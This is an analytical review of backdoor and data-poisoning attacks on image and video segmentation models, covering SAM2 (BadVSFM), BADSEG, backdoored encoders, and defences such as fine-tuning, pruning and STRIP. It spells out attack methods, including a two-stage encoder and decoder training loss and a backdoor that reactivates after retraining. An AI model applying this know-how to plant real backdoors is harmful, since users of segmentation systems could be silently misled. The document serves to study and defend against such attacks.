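*Segment Anything* (Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAM, which has three parts. A large image encoder turns the picture into a grid of features. A small prompt encoder turns the user's point, box or mask into features. A small mask decoder combines the two sets of features and gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the marked object. The image encoder never receives the prompt, so it runs only once per picture. For each new prompt, only the prompt encoder and mask decoder run again, which takes about 50 milliseconds.

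A click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM returns several masks for a single click and estimates the quality of each. Its training data has 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images, and the masks have no class names.

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extends SAM to video. After the user marks an object in one frame, SAM2 follows it through all the others. It keeps a memory of recent frames and every prompted frame, along with their masks, and combines the features of each new frame with this memory before decoding. On a still image the memory is empty and SAM2 behaves like SAM. Because an object in a video can disappear behind another, SAM2 also predicts whether the object is visible. An empty mask is therefore a normal output for SAM2, whereas SAM was designed on the assumption that there is always something to outline where the user clicks.

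Without classes, an attacker cannot turn a car into road and can only falsify which pixels the mask covers. *Attack-SAM*, an early study of adversarial examples against SAM, accordingly (*Attack-SAM*, 2023) made removing the mask its goal. Zhang and colleagues, who designed BADSEG, distinguish three attacks. The trigger can distort the mask, erase it or add a false mask where there is no object. In this example, the user has clicked on the object on the left:

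```
true mask      distorted      erased         invented
. . . . . .    . . . . . .    . . . . . .    . . . . . .
. # # . . .    . # . . . .    . . . . . .    . # # . # #
. # # . . .    . # # # # .    . . . . . .    . # # . # #
. . . . . .    . . . . . .    . . . . . .    . . . . . .
```

The prompt also affects how the attacker writes the false label. A Cityscapes image has one correct label map, but an image in SAM's training data has about 100 masks, and the prompt determines which one is correct. To distort masks, the attacker has to alter each one separately, but to erase them, the attacker can use the same empty mask for every image and prompt. Erasure therefore resembles the 2021 road-scene attack and should be just as easy to plant.

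### Plain poisoning of SAM2

BadSAM, a 2023 backdoor described briefly in *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023), targeted the original SAM. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, a different group from the one behind BADSEG, were the first to attack SAM's video successors, in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025).

The first experiment used the BadNets method. SAM2 was fine-tuned for five rounds on DAVIS, a set of 150 short videos, with a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. Each poisoned frame had a single-colour patch of 40×40 pixels in the bottom right corner and an empty mask as its label. In the test, every frame carried the patch, and the attack succeeded on a frame only if the predicted mask was completely empty.

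The attack succeeded on 3.5 per cent of frames with point prompts and on none with box or mask prompts. A SAM2 without a backdoor returned an empty mask for 2.1 per cent of the frames with point prompts, so the backdoor accounts for about 1.4 points at most. Three other triggers (a faint blended texture, a slight warping and the mixed amplitudes of FIBA) reached at most 4.0 per cent. On LVOS, which has longer videos, all four triggers had a success rate of zero.

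The poisoned frames did affect the model, however. On clean frames with point prompts, its mIoU (here the overlap with the true mask, averaged over frames) was 54.8 per cent, compared with 64.2 per cent for the clean reference model. Both models had the same number of training rounds, so the false masks probably caused most of this loss. The model seems to have learned something from them that it applied to all frames, with or without the patch.

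The researchers' own explanation is similar. They compared the gradients of clean and triggered frames, which determine how training changes the image encoder's parameters. For a clean gradient $g_c$ and a triggered one $g_t$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(g_c, g_t) = \frac{g_c \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_c \rVert\, \lVert g_t \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if both frames change the parameters in the same direction, 0 if the directions are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For plain BadNets, the mean and median were between 0.26 and 0.29, and only 4.8 per cent of the pairs were negative. Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns to treat both kinds of frame alike instead of recognising the patch.

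They call these gradients largely aligned, which is a strong description of directions about 74 degrees apart. Still, two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions would be almost exactly perpendicular, so the gradients do agree to some extent. This agreement is harder to interpret because the paper does not specify which masks were used as labels for the triggered frames in this measurement. If the true masks were used, similar gradients would be unsurprising because the two pictures are nearly identical.

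Attention maps, which show the parts of the frame that the image encoder draws on most, were almost the same with and without the patch. They highlighted the main object and parts of the background but not the patch. The encoder does not receive the prompt, so it probably highlights the object because the object is prominent in the video. The abstract describes this as attention staying on the object that the prompt marks, but the prompt cannot be the reason. The prompt can only counteract the trigger later, in the decoder, where a box or a mask gives strong evidence of where the object is.

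The training may also have been too weak. Gu and colleagues had to change the step size before some of their 2017 attacks worked. Zhang, Sun and colleagues kept SAM2's default settings, which include a small step size, and do not report results for plain BadNets with more rounds or a higher poisoning rate.

### Training the encoder first

Their own attack, BadVSFM, requires control of training. The attacker downloads SAM2, fine-tunes it in two stages and publishes the result. The first stage changes only the image encoder $f$. The attacker picks an arbitrary target image $x^*$ and uses a clean reference encoder $f'$ to minimise

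$$\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x \in D_t} \lVert f(x) - f'(x^*) \rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} \lVert f(x) - f'(x) \rVert^2$$

The first term gives every triggered frame in $D_t$ the features of the target image, and the second keeps the features of the clean frames in $D_c$ unchanged. The second stage trains only the decoder, teaching it to return an empty mask for triggered frames, whatever the prompt, and to match the clean reference decoder on all other frames. The whole process takes 167 minutes, compared with 98 for ordinary fine-tuning.

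The table gives results on DAVIS, in per cent, including tests in which the researchers used only one of the stages.

| | Success, point | Success, box | Success, mask | Clean mIoU, point | Clean mIoU, box | Clean mIoU, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 64.2 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| Plain BadNets | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 54.8 | 84.5 | 89.1 |
| Encoder stage only | 94.4 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 72.6 | 86.5 |
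| Decoder stage only | 3.9 | 0 | 0 | 51.2 | 78.4 | 84.7 |
| Both stages | 93.0 | 92.2 | 48.3 | 55.6 | 85.2 | 89.5 |

Most of the attack's success comes from the encoder stage. After it, the decoder receives the features of a different picture and usually finds nothing at the place the user marked, even though it was not trained to return an empty mask. The decoder stage mainly restores lost clean accuracy, though it also adds nine points to the success rate with mask prompts. Used alone, the decoder stage produces almost no successful attacks, even though its loss explicitly rewards empty masks for triggered frames. This is better evidence than the gradients that the encoder is the obstacle, apparently because an unaltered encoder does not pass on the patch in a form that the decoder can easily learn to use.

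With a mask prompt, the user supplies the object's true outline in the first frame. SAM2 keeps that frame in memory for the rest of the video, so the decoder can use a correct mask even when the features of the current frame are wrong. This probably explains the lower success rate. Raising the poisoning rate to 15 per cent partly overcame this effect, and the attack then succeeded on 74.3 per cent of frames with mask prompts.

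Memory may have the opposite effect with points and boxes. If the patch empties the mask in the first frame, SAM2 stores the empty mask and has no correct one to use in later frames. The success rate would then partly measure how one early error spreads. The patch appeared in every frame, so it is unclear whether a briefly visible patch would be enough.

The position of the patch hardly affects BadVSFM. In six tests with the patch in different corners, in the centre or at a random position, success with point prompts stayed between 92.8 and 95.4 per cent. BADSEG's car-to-road attack became much weaker when the patch moved off the car. The difference makes sense because BadVSFM replaces the features of the whole frame. This also makes the attack unselective, since it is meant to remove every object the user marks. Zhang, Sun and colleagues did not try to erase only the object that carries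 the patch.

They describe clean accuracy as largely preserved, but they mostly compare BadVSFM with the other poisoned models. Against the model without a backdoor, mIoU fell by 8.6 points with point prompts. The outlines suffered more. The paper also reports J&F, the average of the overlap and a score for how well the predicted outline fits. For point prompts, J&F fell from 52.6 to 37.7 per cent, which means that the outline score fell from

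$$2 \times 52.6 - 64.2 = 41.0 \quad\text{to}\quad 2 \times 37.7 - 55.6 = 19.8$$

or by about half. A user who knew how precisely SAM2 normally traces objects could notice this without ever seeing the trigger.

BadVSFM also works with other triggers and models. With the faint texture, the attack's success rate on DAVIS was 95.3 per cent for point prompts and 66.1 per cent for mask prompts. With the FIBA trigger, the rates were only 64.9 and 26.3 per cent. EdgeTAM, a version of SAM2 for phones, was about as vulnerable as SAM2 with point and box prompts. The researchers also tried adding a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball to each frame as the trigger, and the attack succeeded 91 to 94 per cent of the time with point prompts. They call these real-world objects, but they generated them with an image-editing procedure rather than filming them.

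Digital changes to the patch give some indication of how well a printed one might work. Halving the patch's size lowered success with point prompts from 91.8 to 76.4 per cent, and covering three quarters of it lowered success to 68.1 per cent. Strong JPEG compression, however, raised success with mask prompts from 42.7 to 76.1 per cent. Compression may make SAM2 lose objects even without a backdoor, but the paper gives no results for the clean model on compressed frames.

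Replacing the mask with a false one was harder than emptying it. When the target was a circle in the middle of the frame, the average overlap between the output and the circle was 42.0 per cent for point prompts, 38.0 for box prompts and 14.7 for mask prompts. These averages are not comparable with the share of empty frames, because 42 per cent could mean a perfect circle in 42 per cent of frames or a poor one in all of them. Some of the overlap may not come from the backdoor, because a correct mask of an object near the middle of the frame would also overlap the circle.

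### Poisoned data alone on still images

The attacker in BADSEG-SAM, the version of BADSEG for promptable models, only supplies training data. As in the other BADSEG attacks, the attacker uses a surrogate model to help choose the patch, then alters the masks of the poisoned images. Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 91.3 per cent for distorting masks, 90.8 per cent for erasing them and 91.7 per cent for inventing them.

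The model, which the paper calls SAM, is a small version of SAM2 used on still images. The images come from LabPics, a set of 2,187 photographs of chemistry experiments and everyday scenes, such as somebody handling a drink. The set includes an outline for each material in a mostly transparent vessel.

Zhang and colleagues report few results for this test besides the three success rates. They do not give the type of prompt, the poisoning rate, the parts of the model they trained or the accuracy on clean images. They also do not report how a model without a backdoor scores on triggered images. This baseline matters more here than for cars labelled as people, because a model without a backdoor can easily miss part of a transparent object, or outline the whole glass when the user clicks on the liquid.

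### What could reconcile the two results

Video is unlikely to be the main reason. On the first frame of a video, SAM2 has no memory and works as it does on a still image. DAVIS videos average about 70 frames, so an attack that succeeded only on first frames would score about 1.4 per cent if the score includes those frames. Plain BadNets scored zero with box prompts on DAVIS, so it apparently failed on first frames too.

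The two papers also count success differently. BADSEG normally counts victim pixels, so for an erased mask the success rate is presumably the share of the object's pixels that the mask no longer covers. If an object covers 10,000 pixels in every frame and the trigger removes 9,100 of them from the mask, the attack scores 91 per cent by pixels but zero by the rule in BadVSFM, because no mask is completely empty.

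Plain BadNets could therefore have removed much of each mask in DAVIS and still scored zero. Zhang, Sun and colleagues do not report the overlap between predicted and true masks on triggered frames, which would show whether it did. Their attention maps are evidence against this, because an encoder that responded to the patch strongly enough to remove most of an object would probably produce different maps with and without the patch.

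Differences in training seem more important. In most of their other experiments, Zhang and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the images, four times the share in the plain BadNets test on SAM2. If they did the same on LabPics and trained the whole model with larger steps, the encoder may have learned to recognise the patch without a separate training stage. If they trained only the decoder, their result would directly contradict that of BadVSFM, whose decoder stage failed on its own.

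The data could also matter. LabPics shows a narrow range of scenes with materials in glass, so SAM2 may have to change more to fit these images than to fit the ordinary objects in DAVIS. An encoder that is still changing should learn a new pattern more easily. The choice of patch is a less likely explanation, because four quite different triggers failed on SAM2 and BADSEG's trigger search made little difference in semantic segmentation.

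The papers therefore do not settle whether someone who only supplies data can plant a backdoor in SAM2. Researchers could test this by training one model on one dataset with plain BadNets, varying the poisoning rate and which parts of the model they train, and counting both pixels and empty masks. For now, there is stronger evidence that an attacker who controls training can plant one, because BadVSFM includes a fair baseline, several models and tests of each stage.

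### SAM 3 and backdoored encoders

*SAM 3* (2025), from Meta, adds prompts in words. Given a phrase such as "yellow school bus", it finds and outlines every matching object. This restores something like a victim class, because an attacker could try to make the model miss only the objects that match a certain phrase. No published backdoor appears to target SAM 3 yet, but *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) attacks it with adversarial examples. That paper explains that SAM 3's detector and tracker share one encoder, whose features do not depend on the prompt. A backdoor in that encoder could therefore affect both parts. Research on attacks against SAM2 is also sparse. In November 2026, *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026) named four direct studies, including BadVSFM.

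Many other vision systems build on an encoder that somebody else has trained. *BadEncoder* (2021) showed that classifiers built on a backdoored encoder inherit the backdoor, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) extended this to models that describe images in words. The user's own training can weaken these backdoors, as Gu and colleagues found with Swedish traffic signs. The success rate of the attack in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), for instance, drops from 99 per cent to zero if the user retrains every layer.

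*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that survives such retraining. The attacker first computes a faint pattern that works on simulated versions of the user's finished model. Next, the attacker trains the encoder on images from the user's likely task, with and without the pattern, and then trains it to stop responding to the pattern. The published encoder seems harmless, but the user's training on clean data reactivates the backdoor.

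In one test, the attacker and the user had different collections of aerial photographs. After the user's training, a ResNet-50 network labelled 94.1 per cent of triggered images as a car park. The rate was 87.5 per cent when Jin and colleagues excluded real car parks and counted only images whose label changed because of the trigger. They also attacked DINOv2, an encoder that others use for segmentation and depth, but they tested only classification. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a method for detecting triggered images in such encoders, was likewise tested on tasks such as classification and captioning.

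Adversarial examples suggest that the effect could reach pixel-level output. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) altered images to disturb DINOv2's features, which disrupted depth maps and segmentation. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that one altered image could mislead both a classifier and a segmentation model built on the same encoder. Neither study shows that an attacker can make the model output a chosen map.

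The closest test of a backdoored encoder in a dense task is BadVSFM's encoder stage on its own, which paired a poisoned encoder with SAM2's unmodified decoder. With point prompts, 94 per cent of the masks came out empty. However, someone who builds a segmentation or depth model on a downloaded encoder trains a new decoder on clean images, and there seems to be no published test of whether a backdoor survives this. If it did, a model whose encoder gives every triggered image the features of one picture would probably output that picture's map each time, like the road scene of 2021. To hide only the cars, the attacker would have to change the features at the cars' positions and leave the rest of the grid intact.

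## Why the same attack scores differently across studies

Like the two papers on SAM2, studies of semantic segmentation disagree, and their published success rates for the same attack differ by more than 80 points. The table compares results for the black-line attack of 2021, the Hello Kitty attack (IBA) and the checkerboard attack (OFBA), all without any defence. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for nearest-neighbour injection and the second for pixel random labelling.

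| Attack | Tested by | Dataset and classes | Network | Poisoned | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Li and colleagues | ADE20K, person to palm | Three networks | Nearly 20% | 77.9–83.2 |
| 2021 | Lan and colleagues | Cityscapes, car to road | DeepLabv3 | 5% | 35.4 |
| 2021, natural trigger | *ConSeg* | Cityscapes, rider to road | Six networks | 10% | 73.7–95.7 |
| 2021 | Zhang and colleagues | BDD100K, car to road | ConvNeXt-T | Probably 20% | 18.2 |
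| IBA | Lan and colleagues | PASCAL VOC, person to background | DeepLabv3 | 10% | 98.0 / 98.1 |
| IBA | *ConSeg* | PASCAL VOC, person to cat | DeepLabV3+ | 10% | 99.5 |
| IBA | Brosch and Maag | PASCAL VOC, person to background | DeepLabV3+ | 10% | 12.2 / 15.0 |
| IBA | Lan and colleagues | Cityscapes, car to road | SegFormer, small | 10% | 93.3 / 95.4 |
| IBA | Brosch and Maag | Cityscapes, car to road | SegFormer, large | 10% | 26.4 / 28.7 |
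| IBA | Zhang and colleagues | BDD100K, car to road | ConvNeXt-T | Probably 20% | 83.1 |
| OFBA | Lan and colleagues | Cityscapes, car to road | DeepLabv3 | 10% | 60.1 |
| OFBA | Brosch and Maag | Cityscapes, car to road | DeepLabV3+ | 10% | 60.8 |
| OFBA | Zhang and colleagues | BDD100K, car to road | ConvNeXt-T | Probably 20% | 78.6 |

Zhang and colleagues do not give the poisoning rate or the classes they used for the three older attacks. But the scores they list for their own attacks in the same comparison come from their experiments at a 20 per cent poisoning rate, and their standard test of hiding objects makes the model label cars as road.

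Chance is unlikely to explain the large gaps. Lan and colleagues repeated some of their tests three times, and the standard deviations were between 0.9 and 4.6 points.

### One definition, two ways to average

For attacks with one victim class, the papers define the success rate in nearly the same way. When the attack makes a car appear on a road, Zhang et al. and Brosch and Maag both count only the intended region. *ConSeg* counts the pixels that the attack manipulates but doesn't specify the denominator.

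The definitions leave some room for different ways of averaging. Brosch and Maag pool the victim pixels of all triggered images, and the formula that Lan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use suggests the same. But a program could also compute the rate for each image and then average the rates. Suppose a model makes these predictions on four images:

| Image | Car pixels | Labelled as road | Rate |
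|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 38,000 | 95% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The two averages are

$$\text{by pixel: } \frac{38{,}500}{44{,}000} = 87.5\% \qquad\qquad \text{by image: } \frac{95+20+10+0}{4} \approx 31\%$$

If the attack works on small cars instead, averaging by image gives the higher score. Success rates of 5, 90, 90 and 90 per cent average 13 per cent by pixel and 69 per cent by image.

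Even so, averaging cannot plausibly explain the gap on PASCAL VOC. If the same predictions scored 98 per cent by pixel and 12 per cent by image, the 12 per cent of images with the most person pixels would have to contain at least 98 per cent of all person pixels. PASCAL VOC photographs usually show their objects prominently, so person pixels are spread over many more images than that.

The number of test images can matter more. *ConSeg* reports a success rate of 97.4 per cent with the trigger 230 pixels from its training position, but only two test images had room for the trigger there.

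### The 2021 attack: 80 per cent or 18

Zhang and colleagues changed the dataset, the classes and the network, and probably the trigger as well. They report a PSNR of 10.7 decibels between the poisoned images and the originals, which corresponds to an average squared difference of

$$10^{-10.74/10} \approx 0.084$$

on a scale where 1 means that every pixel changed from white to black. The trigger must therefore have covered at least 8.4 per cent of the image. The original line was eight pixels wide and would cover that much only in an image less than 96 pixels high. Unless they calculated PSNR in an unusual way, their trigger was much larger than the original. A larger trigger should be easier to learn, which makes the low success rate more surprising.

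A more likely cause is the share of victim objects that the attacker relabelled, though none of the papers tests this. Li and colleagues relabelled the people in about four fifths of the ADE20K training images containing people. Most street images contain cars, so at a poisoning rate of 20 per cent the network trains on roughly four correctly labelled images with cars for every poisoned one.

The results on clean images suggest that the models trained with the black line did not score well by ignoring the line and labelling everyone as a palm tree, which could have worked with so many people labelled that way. People cover 1.6 per cent of the pixels in ADE20K, so a model that did this would lose up to 1.6 points of pixel accuracy. The models trained with the black line stayed within 0.3 points of the models without a backdoor. The models with a wall as the trigger lost 1.3 to 1.5 points,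 which supports the suspicion that they relabel people in ordinary photographs.

Label balance does not fully explain the difference, because Lan and colleagues reached 35 per cent with a lower poisoning rate than Zhang and colleagues probably used. Cropping during training may also affect the scores. If a random crop removes the line at the top of an image but keeps the relabelled cars, the network learns from false labels without the trigger. Turner and colleagues saw a similar effect with fixed patches on classifiers. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how they cropped their images.

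The high scores in *ConSeg* are hard to compare with either result. Its version of the 2021 attack uses a natural trigger, and the example image shows a building. Buildings are common in street scenes, so correctly labelled images that contain them should conflict with the backdoor, unless the trigger was one particular building pasted into each image.

### Hello Kitty on PASCAL VOC

Brosch and Maag used the same patch size, classes and poisoning rate as Lan and colleagues, but a much smaller training set. Lan and colleagues used an extended version of PASCAL VOC with 10,582 training images, so a rate of 10 per cent meant about 1,058 poisoned images. Brosch and Maag used the original 1,464 training images, so the same rate meant about 146.

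Lan and colleagues' experiments at lower poisoning rates suggest that the number of poisoned images is decisive. With nearest-neighbour injection, their attack succeeded on 12.3 per cent of pixels with about 212 poisoned images and on 83.7 per cent with about 317. Brosch and Maag used fewer poisoned images than either of these experiments and measured 12.2 per cent. Their result therefore agrees with the original paper when compared by number of poisoned images instead of by rate.

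An attack can still succeed with few poisoned images. *ConSeg* poisoned about 204 images and reports a success rate of 99.5 per cent for IBA on DeepLabV3+. It used cat instead of background as the target and shrank the images to 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 512 by 512 in Brosch and Maag's tests. If the patch was 15 pixels wide in both studies, it covered four times as large a share of the image in *ConSeg*. Lan and colleagues found that enlarging the patch from 9 to 15 pixels raised the success rate on PASCAL VOC from 21 to 75 per cent.

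Brosch and Maag's full results without defenses show another pattern. All but the last three attacks hide an object, and all figures are percentages.

| Attack | Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ | Cityscapes, SegFormer | VOC, DeepLabV3+ | VOC, SegFormer | ADE20K, DeepLabV3+ | ADE20K, SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, nearest neighbour | 88.6 | 26.4 | 12.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| IBA, random labels | 97.4 | 28.7 | 15.0 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
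| *ConSeg* | 86.2 | 89.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| OFBA | 60.8 | 45.3 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| BADSEG, car or person | 95.5 | 87.4 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| BADSEG, car to person | 97.0 | 86.2 | – | – | – | – |
| BADSEG, road to car | 96.9 | 94.1 | – | – | – | – |
| BADSEG, pavement to road | 96.8 | 95.5 | – | – | – | – |

On PASCAL VOC, the two attacks that put the patch on the person succeeded on more than 92 per cent of the pixels, while those that normally put the trigger elsewhere stayed below 17. With few examples, a network may learn to relabel the object under a patch long before it learns to relabel one at a distance. (The paper's text credits the 99.7 per cent to *ConSeg*, but its table gives that score to OFBA.)

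Some of the lowest scores may reflect ordinary errors rather than a backdoor. When a model misses part of a person, it usually labels those pixels as background, which is also the attacker's target label. Brosch and Maag do not report how often a model without a backdoor makes this error.

### SegFormer on Cityscapes

Lan and colleagues used MiT-B0, the smallest version of SegFormer's encoder, and Brosch and Maag used MiT-B5, the largest. The image size probably differed too. Lan and colleagues halved the width and height of the Cityscapes images, while Brosch and Maag mention resizing only for the other two datasets. If Brosch and Maag kept the full size, their 55-pixel patch covered 0.14 per cent of the image, compared with the 0.58 per cent it would cover at half the width and height.

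Neither difference explains the results well. DeepLabV3+ learned both versions of IBA from the same data, so for patch size to be the explanation, a smaller patch would have to affect SegFormer far more than DeepLabV3+. The large SegFormer also learned the *ConSeg* attack, so it can respond to a trigger that is not on the car.

Both sets of numbers warrant caution. In an appendix, Lan and colleagues list the same twelve success rates for pixel random labelling (three networks at four distances) at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent as at 10 per cent. For DeepLabv3 at 10 per cent, the appendix gives 90.4 per cent, but the main results give 95.1. The 95.4 per cent for SegFormer comes from these duplicated rows, so it may belong to the other poisoning rate.

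One of Brosch and Maag's eight backdoored SegFormer models scored only 48.3 per cent mIoU on clean images, while the other seven averaged 79.7. They do not say which attack was used on that model. If it was one of the IBA models, a failed training run may explain its low success rate, but that would account for only one of the two low rates. Training both encoders on the same poisoned images would show whether encoder size is the cause.

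### Failure on ADE20K

Brosch and Maag found that all five attacks they tested were too weak on ADE20K to be worth defending against. This does not contradict the 2021 paper, because they did not test its attack. They also tried to make the model label cars as road and poisoned 10 per cent of the images, whereas the 2021 attack targeted people, to be labelled as palm trees, and poisoned nearly 20 per cent.

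Nine of the ten success rates lie between 2.4 and 3.2 per cent, although the attacks use very different triggers. These rates probably reflect how often an ordinary model mistakes cars for road. OFBA and BADSEG worked on the other two datasets, so the shared setup is a more likely cause of the low rates than weaknesses in the individual attacks.

One possible reason is how Brosch and Maag chose the images to poison. Only about one in six ADE20K training images contains a car. If they drew 10 per cent of all images at random, only about 320 of the 2,021 selected would contain a car to relabel. This would hardly matter on Cityscapes, where most images have cars. Brosch and Maag do not say whether they selected images containing the victim class, or how large the Hello Kitty patch was on ADE20K. Their paper refers to an appendix for a theoretical analysis of the failure, but the appendix does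 not cover ADE20K.

### What other groups have reproduced

The best-supported finding is that a patch can make a convolutional network mislabel cars that the patch does not touch. Lan et al., Zhang et al., and Brosch and Maag all obtained success rates above 80 per cent on street scenes. *ConSeg* reports similar results for riders and pedestrians, but it shares an author with BADSEG, so the two are not fully independent.

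Brosch and Maag also reproduced the four coarse BADSEG attacks on Cityscapes and the *ConSeg* attack on cars. Two groups that did not invent OFBA measured almost the same success rate for it on Cityscapes. These results confirm that the attacks work, but not the explanations for why they work, such as the benefit of stray labels in *ConSeg* or of similar classes in BADSEG.

Only Lan and colleagues have measured how IBA's success changes with distance or tested it with a printed sheet. *ConSeg* casts some doubt on the claim that one patch hides every victim in view. In its example images, IBA changed only the person nearest to the patch, and in another case it also relabelled a dog. No independent team has tested the instance-level and conditional versions of BADSEG. The evidence on whether transformers resist a patch placed away from the victim is contradictory.

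Liao and colleagues reproduced the earlier lane-detection backdoor, but the attacks on crowd counts, depth maps and 3D scenes seem to have no published replication. The person-to-palm experiment of 2021 also seems to have none. Repeating it would take one public dataset and a black line, and varying the share of relabelled people would test the most likely explanation for the drop from 80 per cent to 18 per cent.

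## Defences: from classifier methods to repairing label maps

Most backdoor defences come from research on classifiers, where a trigger that changes the label changes the model's whole output. In a label map, a trigger may change only 5 per cent of the output, so several classifier methods lose most of their effectiveness. The best results so far come from RePAIR (October 2026), which corrects the attacked pixels one by one without altering the model, though only its own designers have tested it.

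### Fine-tuning and pruning

In fine-tuning, the defender trains the suspect model further on images with trustworthy labels. The method does not assume one label per image, so it applies to pixel-level prediction without adaptation. Its weakness is that clean images do not contain the trigger, so training on them does not penalise the model for responding to it. The backdoor fades only as a side effect of other changes to the parameters.

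Lan and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored DeepLabv3 models for ten rounds on part of the Cityscapes training set, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with ConvNeXt-T on BDD100K. The table gives attack success rates (%) by the share of the training images that the defender had in clean form.

| Attack | Tested by | Before | 1% clean | 5% clean | 10% clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, random placement | Lan and colleagues | 93.0 | 91.1 | 41.7 | 7.7 |
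| Hello Kitty, nearest neighbour | Lan and colleagues | 95.5 | 95.2 | 59.1 | 55.1 |
| Hello Kitty, random labels | Lan and colleagues | 96.8 | 95.5 | 47.1 | 29.5 |
| Hello Kitty | Zhang and colleagues | 83.1 | 80.2 | 52.6 | 38.7 |
| Checkerboard (OFBA) | Zhang and colleagues | 78.6 | 75.9 | 48.9 | 31.2 |
| BADSEG, car to person | Zhang and colleagues | 93.5 | 92.9 | 60.7 | 49.0 |
| BADSEG, car to road | Zhang and colleagues | 94.3 | 90.5 | 62.0 | 52.9 |
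| BADSEG, road to car | Zhang and colleagues | 98.4 | 97.6 | 72.3 | 58.1 |
| BADSEG, pavement to road | Zhang and colleagues | 93.2 | 91.9 | 68.5 | 56.3 |
| BADSEG, single car to road | Zhang and colleagues | 90.8 | 89.2 | 65.1 | 51.8 |
| BADSEG, red car to road | Zhang and colleagues | 92.0 | 90.7 | 67.2 | 53.9 |

On Cityscapes, 1 per cent is about 30 images, too few for fine-tuning to make much difference. Fine-tuning on 298 images nearly removed the backdoor when the attacker had placed the patch at random, but not when the patch had always been next to a car. One possible reason, which neither group tests, is that the model can link a car to a neighbouring patch using nearby features alone, and further training may disturb such short-range links less than long-range ones.

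Zhang and colleagues point out that their attacks kept success rates 10 to 20 points above the strongest older attack, but part of that lead existed before the defence. After fine-tuning on 10 per cent clean data, BADSEG's attacks retained 52 to 60 per cent of their original success and the Hello Kitty attack retained 47 per cent, so the difference in resistance is modest.

Brosch and Maag repeated the test on Cityscapes with 10 per cent clean data. On DeepLabV3+, the success rate of nearest-neighbour injection fell to 56.4 per cent, very close to the earlier result, and that of random labelling fell to 12.4 per cent. But the models' average mIoU on clean images also fell, from 73.3 to 37.7 per cent. This makes the lower success rates hard to interpret, because a damaged model may label cars as neither car nor road, which counts as a failed attack. Ten rounds of training on correct labels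 should not do so much harm. The step size may have been too large, but the paper does not list it. On SegFormer, fine-tuning lowered mIoU by only 2.8 points but did little to weaken the backdoors. The success rate rose in four of the eight attacks and never fell by more than 4.4 points.

Pruning removes neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images, because some of them may serve only the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found such neurons in their traffic-sign detector. In a classifier, a few of them could be enough to override the single label. Lan and colleagues applied pruning unchanged to DeepLabv3 models. They ran clean images through each model, ranked the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer by average activity, and deleted the least active ones. The results below are in per cent.

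| Channels removed | Success, random placement | Success, nearest neighbour | Success, random labels | Clean mIoU, random placement | Clean mIoU, nearest neighbour | Clean mIoU, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| 5 | 89.9 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| 15 | 88.0 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| 30 | 84.3 | 93.5 | 92.7 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 61.0 |

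Removing 30 channels lowered mIoU by 11 to 15 points and the success rate by only 2 to 9, so the least active channels mattered more to ordinary segmentation than to the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues, who also found pruning ineffective, suggest that the trigger's effect is spread over many positions and channels. A simpler explanation may be that, by the last layer, a hidden car's features must resemble those of road. The channels that represent road are active in every street scene, so a defender who prunes inactive channels would leave them in place.

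In Brosch and Maag's tests, removing a tenth of the final-layer channels from DeepLabV3+ raised the success rate of seven of the eight attacks. Clean mIoU fell by less than one point, far less than in the earlier study, and the papers do not explain the difference.

### One score for a whole image

Other defences try to find the triggered images instead of repairing the model. STRIP does this while the model is in use. The defender blends the suspect image with several clean ones and checks how uncertain the predictions become. The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

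$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

which is zero when the model is sure of one class and high when it spreads the probability over many. Blending confuses a classifier if the image is clean. If the image carries a trigger that survives the blending, the classifier keeps predicting the target class, and the entropy stays low. STRIP thus assumes that the trigger determines the entire output.

A segmentation model has an entropy at every pixel. Zhang and colleagues calculated a map of these values and combined it into one score per image. If the score is an average, a local change almost vanishes in it. Suppose that attacked pixels make up a share $a$ of the image and have entropy $h_1$, while the others have entropy $h_0$. The average is

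$$\bar{H} = (1-a)\,h_0 + a\,h_1 = h_0 - a\,(h_0 - h_1)$$

If a car covers 6 per cent of the image and the trigger lowers the entropy of its pixels from 1.0 to 0.2, the average entropy of the image falls from 1.00 to 0.952. Clean scenes also differ, since a crowded square is harder to segment than an empty road. If their averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, the trigger shifts the score by about a third of a standard deviation. A random triggered image would then score lower than a random clean one about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In a classifier, the score is the entropy of a single prediction, so the same drop from 1.0 to 0.2 would shift it by more than five standard deviations.

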